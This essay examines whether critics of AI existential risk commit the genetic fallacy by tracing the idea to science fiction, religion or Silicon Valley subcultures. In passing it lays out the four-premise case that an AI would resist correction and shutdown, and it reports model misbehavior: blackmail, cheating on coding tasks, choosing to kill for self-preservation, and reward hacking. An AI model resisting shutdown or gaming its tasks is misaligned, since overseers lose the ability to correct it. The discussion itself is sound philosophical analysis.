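# The genetic fallacy charge in debates over AI existential risk

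## What the genetic fallacy is

The genetic fallacy is the error of treating a claim's origin as if it settled whether the claim is true, when other reasons for or against it exist. "Genetic" here refers to origin, not heredity. The charge often comes up in arguments about existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Some critics reject this possibility on the grounds that the idea came from science fiction, apocalyptic religion or a few subcultures in Silicon Valley. Defenders answer that these critics have judged the idea by its origin and ignored the reasons for it.

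Those reasons take more than one form. Some people worry that terrorists or rogue states will use AI to design pathogens. The more prominent worry concerns AI systems whose goals clash with human interests, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the reasoning for it step by step. Shortened, it has four premises:

1. People find it very hard to specify exactly what they want an AI system to do, so a powerful system may pursue something its makers did not intend.
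2. Almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running, to acquire resources and to resist changes to the goal.
3. AI may come to exceed human abilities by a wide margin, perhaps quickly, if AI systems can improve themselves.
4. People could not correct or switch off a system that was far more capable than they were and had reason to stop them.

A critic might respond, "This is the plot of a science fiction film," and a defender might reply, "That is the genetic fallacy." Neither remark is evidence for or against any of the four premises.

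Sometimes the two sides disagree about whether anyone has argued from origins. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for some two decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, founded the online forum LessWrong. In one thread there, a commenter conceded that a caricature of people who worry about AI contained a little truth, and suspected that science fiction had influenced Yudkowsky. Another participant asked whether focusing on origins in this way committed the genetic fallacy. The commenter said no, because the belief's origin had no bearing on its validity and the commenter had never offered that origin as evidence. The commenter had separate reasons for thinking Yudkowsky wrong, and did not consider the influence damning, since many people take ideas from fiction.

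A third participant then defended the argument that the first had disowned. This person wrote that origins matter in practice, since peer review would otherwise be pointless, and that Yudkowsky's ideas had not gone through the review most scientists would want before entertaining something so drastic. Someone replied that such a rule of thumb might help a reader who knew nothing else about the matter and had no opinion of the writings themselves. Whether the charge of fallacy is justified therefore depends on what a person infers from the origin and what else that person knows.

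### Definition and history

LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy*, a chapter of Bradley Dowden's logic textbook, defines the fallacy as trying to discredit a claim because of its origin "when such a criticism is irrelevant to the claim". Dowden imagines a friend who is describing a senator's reasons for redrawing electoral districts and mentions that the idea came to the senator in a dream. Anyone who interrupts to say that the reasons must be bad commits the fallacy, because the friend has presented the reasons and the dream doesn't change them.

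Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, found that some logic textbooks count any evaluation of a belief by its causes as the genetic fallacy, whether favorable or unfavorable, while others count only attempts to discredit a belief. The broader definition makes more sense, because an irrelevant origin can no more support a belief than discredit it. In Klement's example, a politician backs a position on gun control because a study showed that voters would otherwise desert her. Her motive does not make the position wrong, nor would her courage make it right if she had taken it at the cost of campaign money. A similar case in the AI debate is Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, mainly to speak freely about the dangers of AI. His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but it cannot show that the four premises are true.

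The relevance condition is the most important part of the definition. Anyone who accuses an argument of the genetic fallacy must show that the origin it mentions is irrelevant to the conclusion, not merely that it mentions one, because origins are sometimes relevant.

In 1926 the American philosopher Mortimer Adler, reviewing Will Durant's *The Story of Philosophy* for *The Nation*, complained that Durant committed "the fallacy of genetic interpretation" throughout the book. Adler described the error in general as substituting psychology for logic. The present term is usually credited to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, whose logic textbook appeared in 1934. Srinivasan explains in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* that Cohen and Nagel described two genetic fallacies. One is to assume that whatever is logically simplest must have come first in time, as early modern writers did when they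 imagined the first humans inventing language or signing a social contract. The other is to suppose that the history of a science, an art or an institution can replace an analysis of its logical structure. Today's usage grew out of the second fallacy and, according to Klement, has widened from scientific theories to beliefs of every kind.

Philosophers of science gave the idea its best-known theoretical backing in the same decade. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, meaning how someone came upon an idea, from the context of justification, meaning how well the facts support it. A physicist may reach a theorem by a route too strange to reconstruct and still present the evidence for it in order. Psychologists and historians study the discovery, but only the justification bears on whether anyone should accept the theorem. According to Srinivasan,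 Reichenbach wrote the book in Istanbul in 1933, after losing his post in Berlin, and apparently wanted to counter the Nazis' condemnation of theories of "Jewish origin", including his own.

The two contexts can overlap. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, borrows the case of a driver who hears a clunking noise and concludes that the car needs servicing. The noise both causes and justifies the belief. Those who defend a strict separation can accept this, since they hold that the noise is evidence because of an independent connection between clunking and faulty cars, not because it started the driver thinking.

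### Kekulé's dream

The standard example involves the chemist August Kekulé, who proposed in 1865 that the carbon atoms of benzene form a ring and later said that the idea had come in a dream of a snake biting its own tail. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy*, an entry in an online catalogue of errors in reasoning, says that a skeptic would commit the fallacy by rejecting the ring because it came from a dream, and that an admirer would also commit it by treating the dream as evidence for the ring.

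The idea's merit depended on whether it survived testing. If benzene is a symmetrical ring of six carbon atoms, each carrying one hydrogen atom, then replacing any one hydrogen with chlorine should give the same compound, and replacing two should give exactly three different compounds. Chemists could check this by making the compounds and counting them, whether or not they had heard of the dream.

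The benzene example is simpler than the dispute about AI because established methods could settle benzene's structure, but nobody can test human extinction by experiment. Researchers can test parts of the case, such as whether present AI systems resist shutdown, but the step from there to a catastrophe still rests on argument and judgment. When a claim can't be tested directly, people naturally ask who formed the judgment and how, which is sometimes reasonable.

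### Ad hominem, guilt by association and Bulverism

Several other errors resemble the genetic fallacy, and a bad argument can contain more than one of them. Dowden's example is a president who dismisses a senator's criticism as "politically motivated". The reply counts as three different errors because it attacks the senator's character, changes the subject and condemns the complaint for its source.

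An ad hominem argument attacks the person who makes a claim, as in "Yudkowsky has no degree, so his argument about the goals of AI systems must be worthless." Many textbooks classify the genetic fallacy as a kind of ad hominem, but someone can commit it without attacking a person, for example by rejecting a claim just because the idea came from a dream.

Facts about a person matter when that person is giving testimony. According to Fallacy Files, a known liar's word deserves little credit, but a liar's argument may still be valid, and anyone can check it. Much of the public debate about AI relies on testimony. Someone who fears AI only because famous researchers say they fear it has good reason to ask about those researchers' expertise, record and financial interests, but those facts matter much less to someone who has worked through the four premises.

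Guilt by association means rejecting a claim because of who else holds it or has supported it. An example is "A convicted fraudster gave money to AI safety research, so the danger must be a fraud too." This kind of argument need not involve the claim's origins, since the fraudster need not have invented the idea or had any part in how other people came to believe it.

In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis coined the name "Bulverism" for assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how they came to make the mistake. He named it after an invented founder, Ezekiel Bulver, who at age five heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Bulver concluded that argument does not require refutation. In the AI debate, a Bulverist might say, "Obviously no machine is going to wipe us out, so the interesting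 question is why clever people need to believe in an apocalypse." Defenders of AI risk can do the same to their critics, for instance by attributing all skepticism to stock options.

A person who commits the genetic fallacy offers a claim's origin as the reason for thinking it false, whereas a Bulverist assumes the claim is false and uses its origin to explain the mistake. Lewis did not object to such explanations once the claim had been shown to be false. If a man believes he has a large bank balance, we find out whether this is wishful thinking by checking his sums, and his psychology becomes relevant only if they are wrong. The LessWrong commenter, whose opponent had also brought up Bulverism, defended himself on these grounds, saying that he had reasons for thinking Yudkowsky wrong and was willing to state them.

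People who make the charge can commit a fallacy of their own, the fallacist's fallacy, which is to conclude that a claim is false because someone has argued for it badly. Suppose a critic says that AI poses no existential risk because the idea comes from films. The argument is poor, but its conclusion could still be correct, and a defender who infers from the critic's fallacy that the danger is real makes a similar error. The philosopher William Lycan uses the label for a slightly different habit, calling a view fallacious without showing where its reasoning fails. Someone does this by saying "That is the genetic fallacy" without checking what the critic was trying to conclude.

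### Three conclusions from one origin

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the first people to write about existential risk from AI did get the idea from novels. A critic could draw any of three conclusions from this:

- (a) The claim is false: advanced AI will not destroy humanity.
- (b) The claim is unsupported: the people who believe it have no good reason to.
- (c) Its promoters have bad aims or do harm, for example by drawing attention away from people whom AI is already hurting.

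The charge of genetic fallacy fits (a) best, because a bad source is usually uninformative. Klement points out that even a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right half the time, so learning that a belief came from one is no evidence that the belief is false. A critic could infer falsehood from a belief's origin only if the source were wrong much more often than right, and such sources are rare. Novelists, for example, would have to be wrong about technology so reliably that a sensible reader could bet against whatever they described.

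With (b), the charge holds only some of the time. Freud traced the belief that good is eventually rewarded, in this life or a later one, to a childlike need for protection. According to Ward, Freud concluded that nobody is justified in holding this belief. That conclusion is weaker than the claim that the belief is false, and it may be correct if the belief has no other support. Similarly, someone who realizes that their fear of AI rests entirely on a film has no support left for it, but this does not affect someone who holds the four premises for other reasons. Philosophers disagree about how much such arguments can show. Srinivasan doubts that they can show a lack of knowledge in general, while Klement describes several valid ways of reasoning from a belief's origin. Yudkowsky himself allowed in a 2008 essay that origins can matter.

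The charge fails against (c), because (c) is not a claim about whether AI is dangerous. *History and the Critique of Social Concepts* accepts that many arguments from the history of a belief do commit the genetic fallacy, but blames some of the confusion on the assumption that a claim deserves criticism only if it is false. A true claim can still serve bad purposes. Srinivasan gives the example of a dispute about human rights. The historian Samuel Moyn argues that talk of human rights has helped powerful states justify intervening abroad and has left room for inequality to grow. The philosopher John Tasioulas objects that this confuses the rights themselves with flawed attempts to realize them. Srinivasan replies that Moyn was describing what the talk does and why it spread, which is compatible with people having the rights. A critic who says that talk of extinction helps AI companies shape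 regulation is also making a claim about effects. That claim may be wrong, but showing that it is takes evidence about companies and regulators.

The charge applies in full once the critic adds "and so there is no such danger", because (c) then becomes a premise for (a). Speakers often leave this last step unspoken, so a listener has to work out whether they took it.

Many objections to the idea of existential risk from AI do not appeal to the idea's origins. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the three that they consider most popular in the media. The first is that talk of existential risk distracts from the harms AI does today. The second is that the danger depends on human failings such as recklessness and greed, which society should tackle anyway, so scenarios of AI takeover need few resources of their own. The third is that humanity will pass several checkpoints before a superintelligent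 system could threaten it, and can stop at any of them. Swoboda and colleagues find all three unconvincing as reasons to set the risk aside, and they do not present the list as complete. The material they draw on does include remarks about sources. For example, they report that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru has questioned the credibility of people who praised AI's potential and then switched to warning of its dangers. Their formal version of the distraction argument leaves this out and uses only premises about effects, such as more hype and investment and a larger role for technology executives in policy debates.

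One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development. His affiliation is a fair reason to look at other surveys of the debate, because readers have to take the authors' word that these are the three most popular objections. But it doesn't justify rejecting the paper's evaluations, which rest on stated premises that anyone can check.

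## "It comes from science fiction" and "it is a religion"

### Science fiction

Writers imagined machines turning on people long before anyone could build such a machine, and some critics think today's fear of AI is left over from their stories. The West Coast Stat Views blog post *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) traces the fear to a trope that goes back at least to Arthur C. Clarke's 1965 story "Dial F for Frankenstein". In the story, the world's telephone network grows so complex that it becomes conscious, and planes crash and missiles launch as it begins to act. In the trope, any sufficiently complex system becomes superintelligent on its own and picks up human traits such as vengefulness and an overpowering survival instinct. The post attributes all this to anthropomorphism and the needs of a plot, and complains that rich and powerful people now believe it.

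Others make the same point about fiction in general. In AP News' *AI Apocalypse?* (2025), Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's harms, attributes the fear to "magical fantastical thinking" that people presumably got from science fiction when they were young. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, accepts that stories about AI can supply metaphors for thought experiments, but not "valid foresights", because they were written as popular drama. Grba adds that engineers who grew up on such stories may treat certain ideas as settled regardless of their merits.

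These critics mostly draw conclusion (b), that believers have no good reason for the belief. They are right that a story is not evidence, but none of the four premises relies on one. Grba also has objections that don't involve fiction, such as that researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence by which to measure how close a machine is to surpassing people, and that forecasters have no past cases against which to check predictions of an unprecedented event. Those objections bear directly on the third premise, that AI may come to far exceed human abilities.

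The crudest form of the science fiction argument goes from "there are stories about this" to "it will not happen", which is conclusion (a). A short forum post, *Current AI harms are also sci-fi*, replies that the same reasoning would rule out harms that have already happened. A 1953 comic showed robots discriminating against one another by the color of their casings. In a 1958 story by Isaac Asimov, a computer predicts a murder and officials put the suspect under house arrest. Critics who want more attention for biased algorithms and predictive policing can't consistently dismiss extinction risk for having appeared in fiction, since the harms they care about appeared there too.

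A commenter on *Current AI harms are also sci-fi* objected that hardly anyone means the crude version, and reconstructed a better one:

1. So far, things like an AI takeover happen only in fiction, and nobody can see how one would come about by well-understood means.
2. Before it could happen, other things known only from fiction, such as advanced nanotechnology, would have to become real.
3. So a person who thinks the threat is imminent is probably treating fiction as a guide to the future.

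This again supports (b), and a list of fictional harms that came true does little to weaken it. Faster-than-light travel, teleportation and antigravity are just as common in fiction and aren't close to happening, so anyone who finds an idea credible largely because they read it in a novel is probably making a mistake. The post's author replied that some people do use the argument to dismiss the risk entirely.

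The argument depends mostly on its first step, which is a claim about the world rather than about where the idea came from. Anyone who relies on that claim has to check whether it still holds, and it no longer holds for machine-made art that wins prizes. The third step also needs support. If someone thinks the threat is imminent because of the four premises, the critic has to say which premise is wrong.

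Fiction has described so many imaginary machines that a machine's appearance in it is barely evidence for or against its ever being built. In *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, published by Religion News Service, the theologian Russell Johnson mentions that Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, credited Clarke's story as an inspiration. So the same minor story may have contributed to both a working technology and a fear that the blog considers baseless.

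Readers have some reason to be cautious about a scenario that comes from fiction. It may feel likely because it is easy to picture, and stories favor the parts that make good scenes, such as a machine that suddenly wakes up and hates its makers. The second premise is only that a system can't achieve its goal once someone has switched it off, which requires neither hatred nor awakening. West Coast Stat Views' complaint about anthropomorphism would apply to that premise only if it rested on an unstated assumption that the system has human traits.

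### Andreessen and the apocalypse cult

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, used both dismissals in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). The essay traces the fear of murderous machines from the Greek myth of Prometheus, whom the gods punished for giving people fire, through *Frankenstein* to the *Terminator* films. Andreessen supposed that such myths exist to make people take the risks of new technology seriously, since fire can burn down a city, but thought that in practice they provoke emotion and displace analysis.

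This would explain why people might fear a harmless technology, but not show that AI is harmless. Andreessen argued for that separately, saying that the fear rests on a category error. In his view, AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and because it isn't alive and evolution never prepared it to fight for survival, it has no wants and will not decide to kill anyone. This is a direct argument for (a) that doesn't depend on where the fear came from. If it succeeded, his history of the myth would be the kind of explanation that C. S. Lewis allowed once someone had shown a belief to be false. But the argument is weak against the second premise, which doesn't require a system to be alive, just as a chess program needn't be alive to defend its king.

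Andreessen also compared the motives behind warnings about AI to those behind Prohibition. Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they sincerely thought it was ruining society, and bootleggers profited from the ban. In the AI debate, he argued, the Baptists are people who truly believe in the danger, while the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation that would protect them from startups and open-source competitors. He also counted researchers and activists as bootleggers if someone pays them to raise the alarm. Even when the Baptists are right, he wrote, the bootleggers use them as cover and usually get what they want.

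This is conclusion (c), a claim about aims and effects. Andreessen said that attacking people's motives was not enough and that their arguments should be considered on the merits. Whether he was right about regulation depends on who lobbied for which rules and who gained from them. The same analysis applies to an investor who argues against regulation.

He then decided to question motives because he considered the believers' position so unscientific and extreme. He wrote that AI risk had become a millenarian cult, a familiar type whose members expect an imminent upheaval to replace the present order with a transformed world. To support the comparison, he copied Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and inserted AI terms in brackets. The arrival of AI became the great transformation, airstrikes on data centers became the dramatic events that could change the world, and bans on AI became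 the "new, purified world". He concluded that the believers had worked themselves into a frenzy, with no special knowledge behind their extreme views, and that their beliefs should not shape laws. The first part of this conclusion is (b), and the second depends on it.

Concern about AI risk fits the definition of millenarianism less closely than it seems to. Millenarians hope for a transformed world, but a world that had banned advanced AI would be much like the present one. Andreessen's own forecast fits the definition at least as well in places, since he expected AI to give every child an infinitely patient tutor and thought full automation would lead to a "material utopia".

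Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, objected that shouting about a cult does not answer the question of whether AI will kill everyone. He was not defending the belief, since he sees no plausible scenario in which AI would do so. His objection is a little unfair to the essay as a whole, because Andreessen's category error argument is an attempt at an answer, but it is right about the cult passage.

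Andreessen returned to the theme in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's San Francisco home. Nobody was hurt. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, the 20-year-old man charged with the attack feared that AI would cause human extinction and had cited Yudkowsky's influence, while his parents and lawyer spoke of a history of mental illness. On the day of the attack, Andreessen wrote on X that those who proselytize for an "apocalypse cult" bear moral and legal responsibility for their followers' violence, and attached a photograph of Charles Manson. Yudkowsky and most other advocates of AI safety condemned the attack. Yudkowsky insisted that only law can prevent extinction.

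The 2026 statement is a (c) claim. Judging it requires knowing what the speakers told their audience and whether that contributed to the attack. The statement has no bearing on (a), because a true warning can also drive someone to violence. Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* makes a more practical (c) argument about the same attack, recommending that people change how they talk about the danger. Johnson draws another (c) conclusion from the likeness to end-times belief. Some Christians find predictions of destruction reassuring because they see them as evidence of God's power, and he thinks visions of AI catastrophe similarly make the technology seem powerful, inevitable and worth investing in.

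### Scholars of religion

Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, compared AI writing with apocalyptic religion years before Andreessen did. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) described three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the expectation of purified bodies fit to live in it. He found the same elements in popular science books about robotics and AI. In a book also titled *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) concentrated on writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to copy their minds into machines and live forever in a perfect world. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci went further by claiming that such beliefs result from the apocalyptic beliefs that pervade Western culture.

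Geraci studied a hope, which is a different belief from the fear of extinction. He draws none of the three conclusions about existential risk, so a critic who cites his work against it needs a further argument. Some people who fear AI also make the comparison to religion. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, told AP News that the scientific case for ideas like Kurzweil's is no stronger than the case for a religious afterlife, and called the race to build a godlike AI "pseudoreligious".

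*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, applies the comparison to the fear itself. Thelot divides millenarian stories into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue, and a utopia. In the AI version, people lose their jobs during the trials, a misaligned superintelligence threatens everyone, and the rescuer is the researcher who solves the alignment problem (making an AI system's goals match human values). Thelot infers from the similarities that policymakers need not give the warnings much weight, and finds them more revealing as a sign of repressed ancient anxieties.

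That inference requires at least (b). Policymakers could reasonably set the warnings aside if nothing supported them, but the six matching stages don't show that nothing does. To show that the rescue can be secular, Thelot imagines scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. A real asteroid on course for Earth would fit the pattern just as well, and governments would be foolish to ignore it for that reason. In the last part of the essay, Thelot turns to (c) and asks who would benefit from the promised utopia when present AI systems already misidentify Black and brown faces and screen out disabled job applicants. That concern doesn't depend on the comparison with religion.

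### Descent, resemblance and untestability

People who call belief in AI risk a religion may mean that the belief descends from religion, that it resembles religion, or that its holders would keep it whatever the evidence. The same three meanings are possible when people apply the label more widely, as the philosopher Émile Torres does in calling a bundle of Silicon Valley ideologies a "secular religion".

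If the belief descends from religion, that explains how people came to consider it, but they may since have found other reasons for it. If it only resembles religion, we learn even less, because similar beliefs can have separate histories. Almost any warning of a great danger involves a threat, a minority who take it seriously and something they want everyone else to do. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a student paper, expresses 95% confidence that predictions about AI parallel religious narratives and that this should lower their credibility "at least to some degree", but is unsure by how much. That depends largely on whether the record of failed doomsday predictions is a fair guide to predictions about AI.

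Only the claim about evidence criticizes the reasoning itself. If people would be equally confident whatever happened, their confidence isn't evidence about the world. This is a charge of type (b), and it doesn't depend on where the belief came from or whether it resembles a church's. Andreessen raised it with better questions than the ones about cults. He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close.

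The founders of Mechanize, an AI company that wants to automate work, developed the complaint at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu 2025), a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will end up with goals alien to human ones and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The essay calls the book's method closer to theology than to science, on the grounds that Yudkowsky and Soares construct untestable theories about beings that don't exist and defend them with parables and long chains of abstract reasoning. It distinguishes this complaint from saying that the book merely sounds religious or is wrong. It counts belief in a flat Earth as wrong but not theological in this sense, since that belief starts from observations,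 however badly interpreted.

Barnett and colleagues want the theory to make falsifiable predictions about weaker systems. They agree that demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares cite misbehavior by existing models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and, in a scenario constructed by the AI company Anthropic, choosing to kill a person for self-preservation. Barnett and colleagues answer that humans also do such things, so the cases fit human-like drives better than alien ones. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to friendly behavior, because a model trained to seem friendly would seem so whatever its goals were. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of plotting to poison everyone.

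Mechanize would lose business if governments halted AI development. That is a good reason to check how its founders represent the book, but it doesn't refute their argument.

One answer is that the decisive evidence may come too late to be useful. Replying to Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter argued that some dangerous behavior may not appear until systems are very capable, so people have to give logical arguments some weight in the meantime. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. gives a reason to expect this. No model at the time could take over or survive without people, so a model had nothing to gain by trying. The absence of attempts was therefore weak evidence about what a stronger model would do.

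This reply is reasonable, but people who explain away the lack of attempts should be able to name something short of catastrophe that would make them less worried. For instance, they might be reassured if researchers learned to read a model's goals from its internal workings and kept finding the intended ones as models became more capable. If they can't name anything, the complaint remains valid against them, though not against someone who holds the four premises with moderate confidence and changes their estimate as results come in.

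People also dispute whether the theory has already made successful predictions. Another commenter on the forum argued that Yudkowsky doesn't deserve credit for foreseeing that AI systems would exploit badly specified goals, because researchers had already seen it happen. In an experiment published in 1998, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle got a reward for riding toward its target and no penalty for riding away, so it went around in circles. The example may reduce Yudkowsky's credit, but it is evidence for the first premise, that people find it hard to specify what they want.

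Barnett and colleagues face a version of the same problem. They expect developers to keep AI safe by releasing systems, finding faults and fixing them, and they note that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. But none of those models was strong enough to resist correction, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the method to fail once a model is. Barnett and colleagues answer that AI will spend a long time at a middle level of power, like Microsoft's, where nobody can simply switch it off but it can't conquer the world, and that people will learn from failures during that time. The two sides disagree about how AI will develop, and comparing either to theologians doesn't help settle that.

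### Löwith, Blumenberg and Moynihan

Thomas Moynihan, a historian and visiting researcher at Cambridge's Center for the Study of Existential Risk, gives the most developed answer to the religious comparison, though he accepts much of it. In his February 2024 essay *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, he finds closer parallels than Andreessen does. Late medieval theologians were troubled by the thought that no human idea of goodness could restrain an all-powerful God. They distinguished the orderly way God had acted from the far wider range of ways God could act, and Moynihan compares this to the distinction between aligned and unaligned superintelligence. Other believers wanted to hasten the end. The Brethren of the Free Spirit, a medieval movement, rejected moral rules in order to become divine, and Moynihan calls them the "spiritual accelerationists of their day".

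Philosophers argued about what such parallels prove long before anyone applied them to AI. In 1949 Karl Löwith claimed that the modern idea of progress is a secular version of Christian eschatology, the doctrine of how history ends. In his view, modern thinkers had kept the belief that history is heading somewhere, without the God who was supposed to be directing it. He concluded that the idea was illegitimate, which in the terms used here means he inferred (b) from descent. Moynihan notes that this conclusion would be fatal for an age whose thinkers prided themselves on having broken with religious dogma.

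Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the idea of progress had its own source. As the apocalypse kept failing to arrive and discoveries and inventions accumulated, people gradually came to see history as something they made themselves. But Christianity had also taught Europeans to expect an answer to the question of what history as a whole is for. When the Christian answer lost credibility, people still asked the question, and they stretched the idea of progress to answer it. Blumenberg called this "reoccupation", meaning that a new idea takes over a role that an old one has left vacant. Progress does badly in that role, since a record of inventions can't reveal the purpose of history, but he blamed the inherited expectation for this, not the more modest idea that knowledge accumulates.

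Moynihan applies this to extinction, which he had argued in a 2020 book is a distinctly modern idea. An apocalypse completes the moral order by finally bringing justice and giving history its meaning, whereas extinction ends that order. It removes the only beings known to make moral judgments and leaves a physical universe with no tendency to restore what they valued. This contrast weakens Andreessen's and Thelot's comparisons, since a world in which AI has killed everyone contains no rewarded believers and no utopia. It doesn't help someone who expects AI to bring either extinction or a permanent paradise, because one of those outcomes is a utopia.

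Moynihan concedes that religious inheritance can still distort how people frame the risk. He thinks the idea of existential risk is especially likely to be stretched to meet old religious needs, and that he may have done this himself at the end of his book, when he wrote about intellect's ultimate triumph over nature. His main example is the hope that a safely aligned AI could bring history to a final, perfect state, which people should then lock in and spread across the universe without delay. Stakes that large can push people into rash decisions. Moynihan expects history to continue as long as reasoning beings exist to revise their values, and would prefer that people work on making the world "survivable rather than solved".

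Moynihan insists that none of this makes the danger unreal. He rejects (a), and accepts (b) only for certain additions to the basic worry. He also observes that people who unmask secular religions tend to assume their own thinking contains no trace of religion, which he doubts is possible for anyone from a culture shaped by monotheism. None of the four premises depends on history having a final state. The distortion he describes is more likely to affect beliefs that people add to the premises and that need separate reasons, such as the belief that the outcome must be total ruin or total success, or that solving alignment once would settle the future for good.

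## "It comes from a Silicon Valley subculture"

### The TESCREAL argument

Other critics trace the fear of AI to a small, recent group of connected movements in and around Silicon Valley. In 2023 Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven of them, and the journal *First Monday* published their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* in 2024. Gebru and Torres set out to explain why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter describes as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. They argue that the goal grew out of the seven movements and, through them, out of twentieth-century eugenics.

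Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* is the transcript of a 2023 conversation in which Torres describes the movements roughly as follows:

- Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings radically.
- Extropians formed the first organized transhumanist movement, around Max More's Extropy Institute in the early 1990s.
- Singularitarians expect an AI system to improve itself until it far surpasses people.
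- Cosmists want to colonize space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalists, many of them readers of Yudkowsky, try to reason and decide better.
- Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermists hold that the value of what people do now depends almost entirely on its effects in the far future.

Gebru and Torres began using the acronym for convenience, because they kept having to explain that the same person belonged to several movements. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects a singularity, has close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism.

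The claimed descent from eugenics begins with early eugenicists who, following Francis Galton, wanted to change the population by influencing who had children. Some of them began to ask why they should stop at the best possible humans instead of creating something better than humans. The biologist Julian Huxley called this idea "transhumanism" in 1957. Genetic engineering later offered a way to alter people within a single generation, which Torres calls the second wave of eugenics. The modern transhumanist movement took shape around 1990. Gebru considers the link to AGI direct because Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote an early book on AGI, wanted AGI in order to create posthuman beings.

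Jaiswal (2025), in a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists four features that Gebru and Torres think the movements share: common roots and overlapping members, an expectation of utopia or apocalypse, widespread discriminatory attitudes, and great influence, partly due to funding from billionaires. As evidence of discriminatory attitudes, Gebru and Torres cite the movements' preoccupation with IQ and support for the work of Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and intelligence. People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023) adds an email in which Bostrom made a racist claim about intelligence, for which he later apologized.

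### What follows from the descent

The paper's main conclusions are of type (c), and none of them implies that AI is harmless. Gebru and Torres argue that the attitudes of the old eugenicists remain common among people building AGI, that the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and centralize power, and that developers use the language of safety to evade accountability.

The charge of genetic fallacy therefore does not apply to most of the paper, but transhumanism's eugenic roots support the accusation less than Gebru and Torres suggest. They present today's attitudes as a result of those roots. Statistics has the same roots, since Galton developed correlation and regression partly to study heredity, yet nobody concludes that a hospital running a regression has eugenic aims. The evidence about living people and existing systems, such as the statements Gebru and Torres quote, does support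 the accusation, and it would be just as damaging if transhumanism had begun somewhere else.

Gebru and Torres also have an engineering argument against AGI that doesn't mention eugenics. If a system has a defined purpose, engineers know what counts as a failure and can test for it. A system meant to do anything has no such limits, so nobody can design adequate tests. They conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks that they can develop safety protocols for. The argument gives a reason to think AGI would be dangerous, and it has something in common with the first premise of the case for existential risk, that people find it very hard to specify exactly what they want.

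Torres in particular can't be arguing for (a), because they have called for a moratorium on AI research. In an earlier passage about technology in general, they wrote that if development continues at its current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". Jacobin (2025) describes another of their worries, that many Silicon Valley leaders want digital beings to replace biological humans. Torres regards this as a preference for human extinction. On that view, AGI is dangerous partly because some of the people building it would welcome that outcome.

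Conclusion (b) appears more in conversation than in the paper. Gebru told the Truthdig audience not to "buy into this super intelligence hype", and wondered whether scientists adopt the belief because they want to feel important. Without a separate argument that the belief is wrong, this is Bulverism. She had a better objection to a version of the belief she heard more than ten years earlier. Someone who had attended an effective altruism conference told her that even a minuscule chance of AI wiping out humanity should outweigh everything else, because so many people could live in the future. Gebru thought this ridiculous, and many people who worry about AI would agree with her, since their estimates of the danger are not minuscule.

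Torres (2025), in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, gives Yudkowsky's record as another reason for doubt. In 1996 Yudkowsky predicted that the singularity would come in 2021, which he soon changed to 2025, and he also expected nanotechnology to kill everyone by 2010. These failures are a reason to discount his testimony, but not the four premises.

The history is most useful when it reveals a value judgment in the definition of existential risk. Bostrom's first paper on the subject defined the term by reference to transhumanism, so the loss of a posthuman future could count as a catastrophe in itself. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* replies that anyone who rejects that utopia has no reason to mourn its loss. This is a fair argument against including lost posthuman futures in the definition, but not against including human extinction,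 because a reader who has no wish to colonize space still has good reason to object to being killed. Torres agrees that eight billion deaths would be bad, but objects to the longtermist view that the absence of trillions of future people would be much worse.

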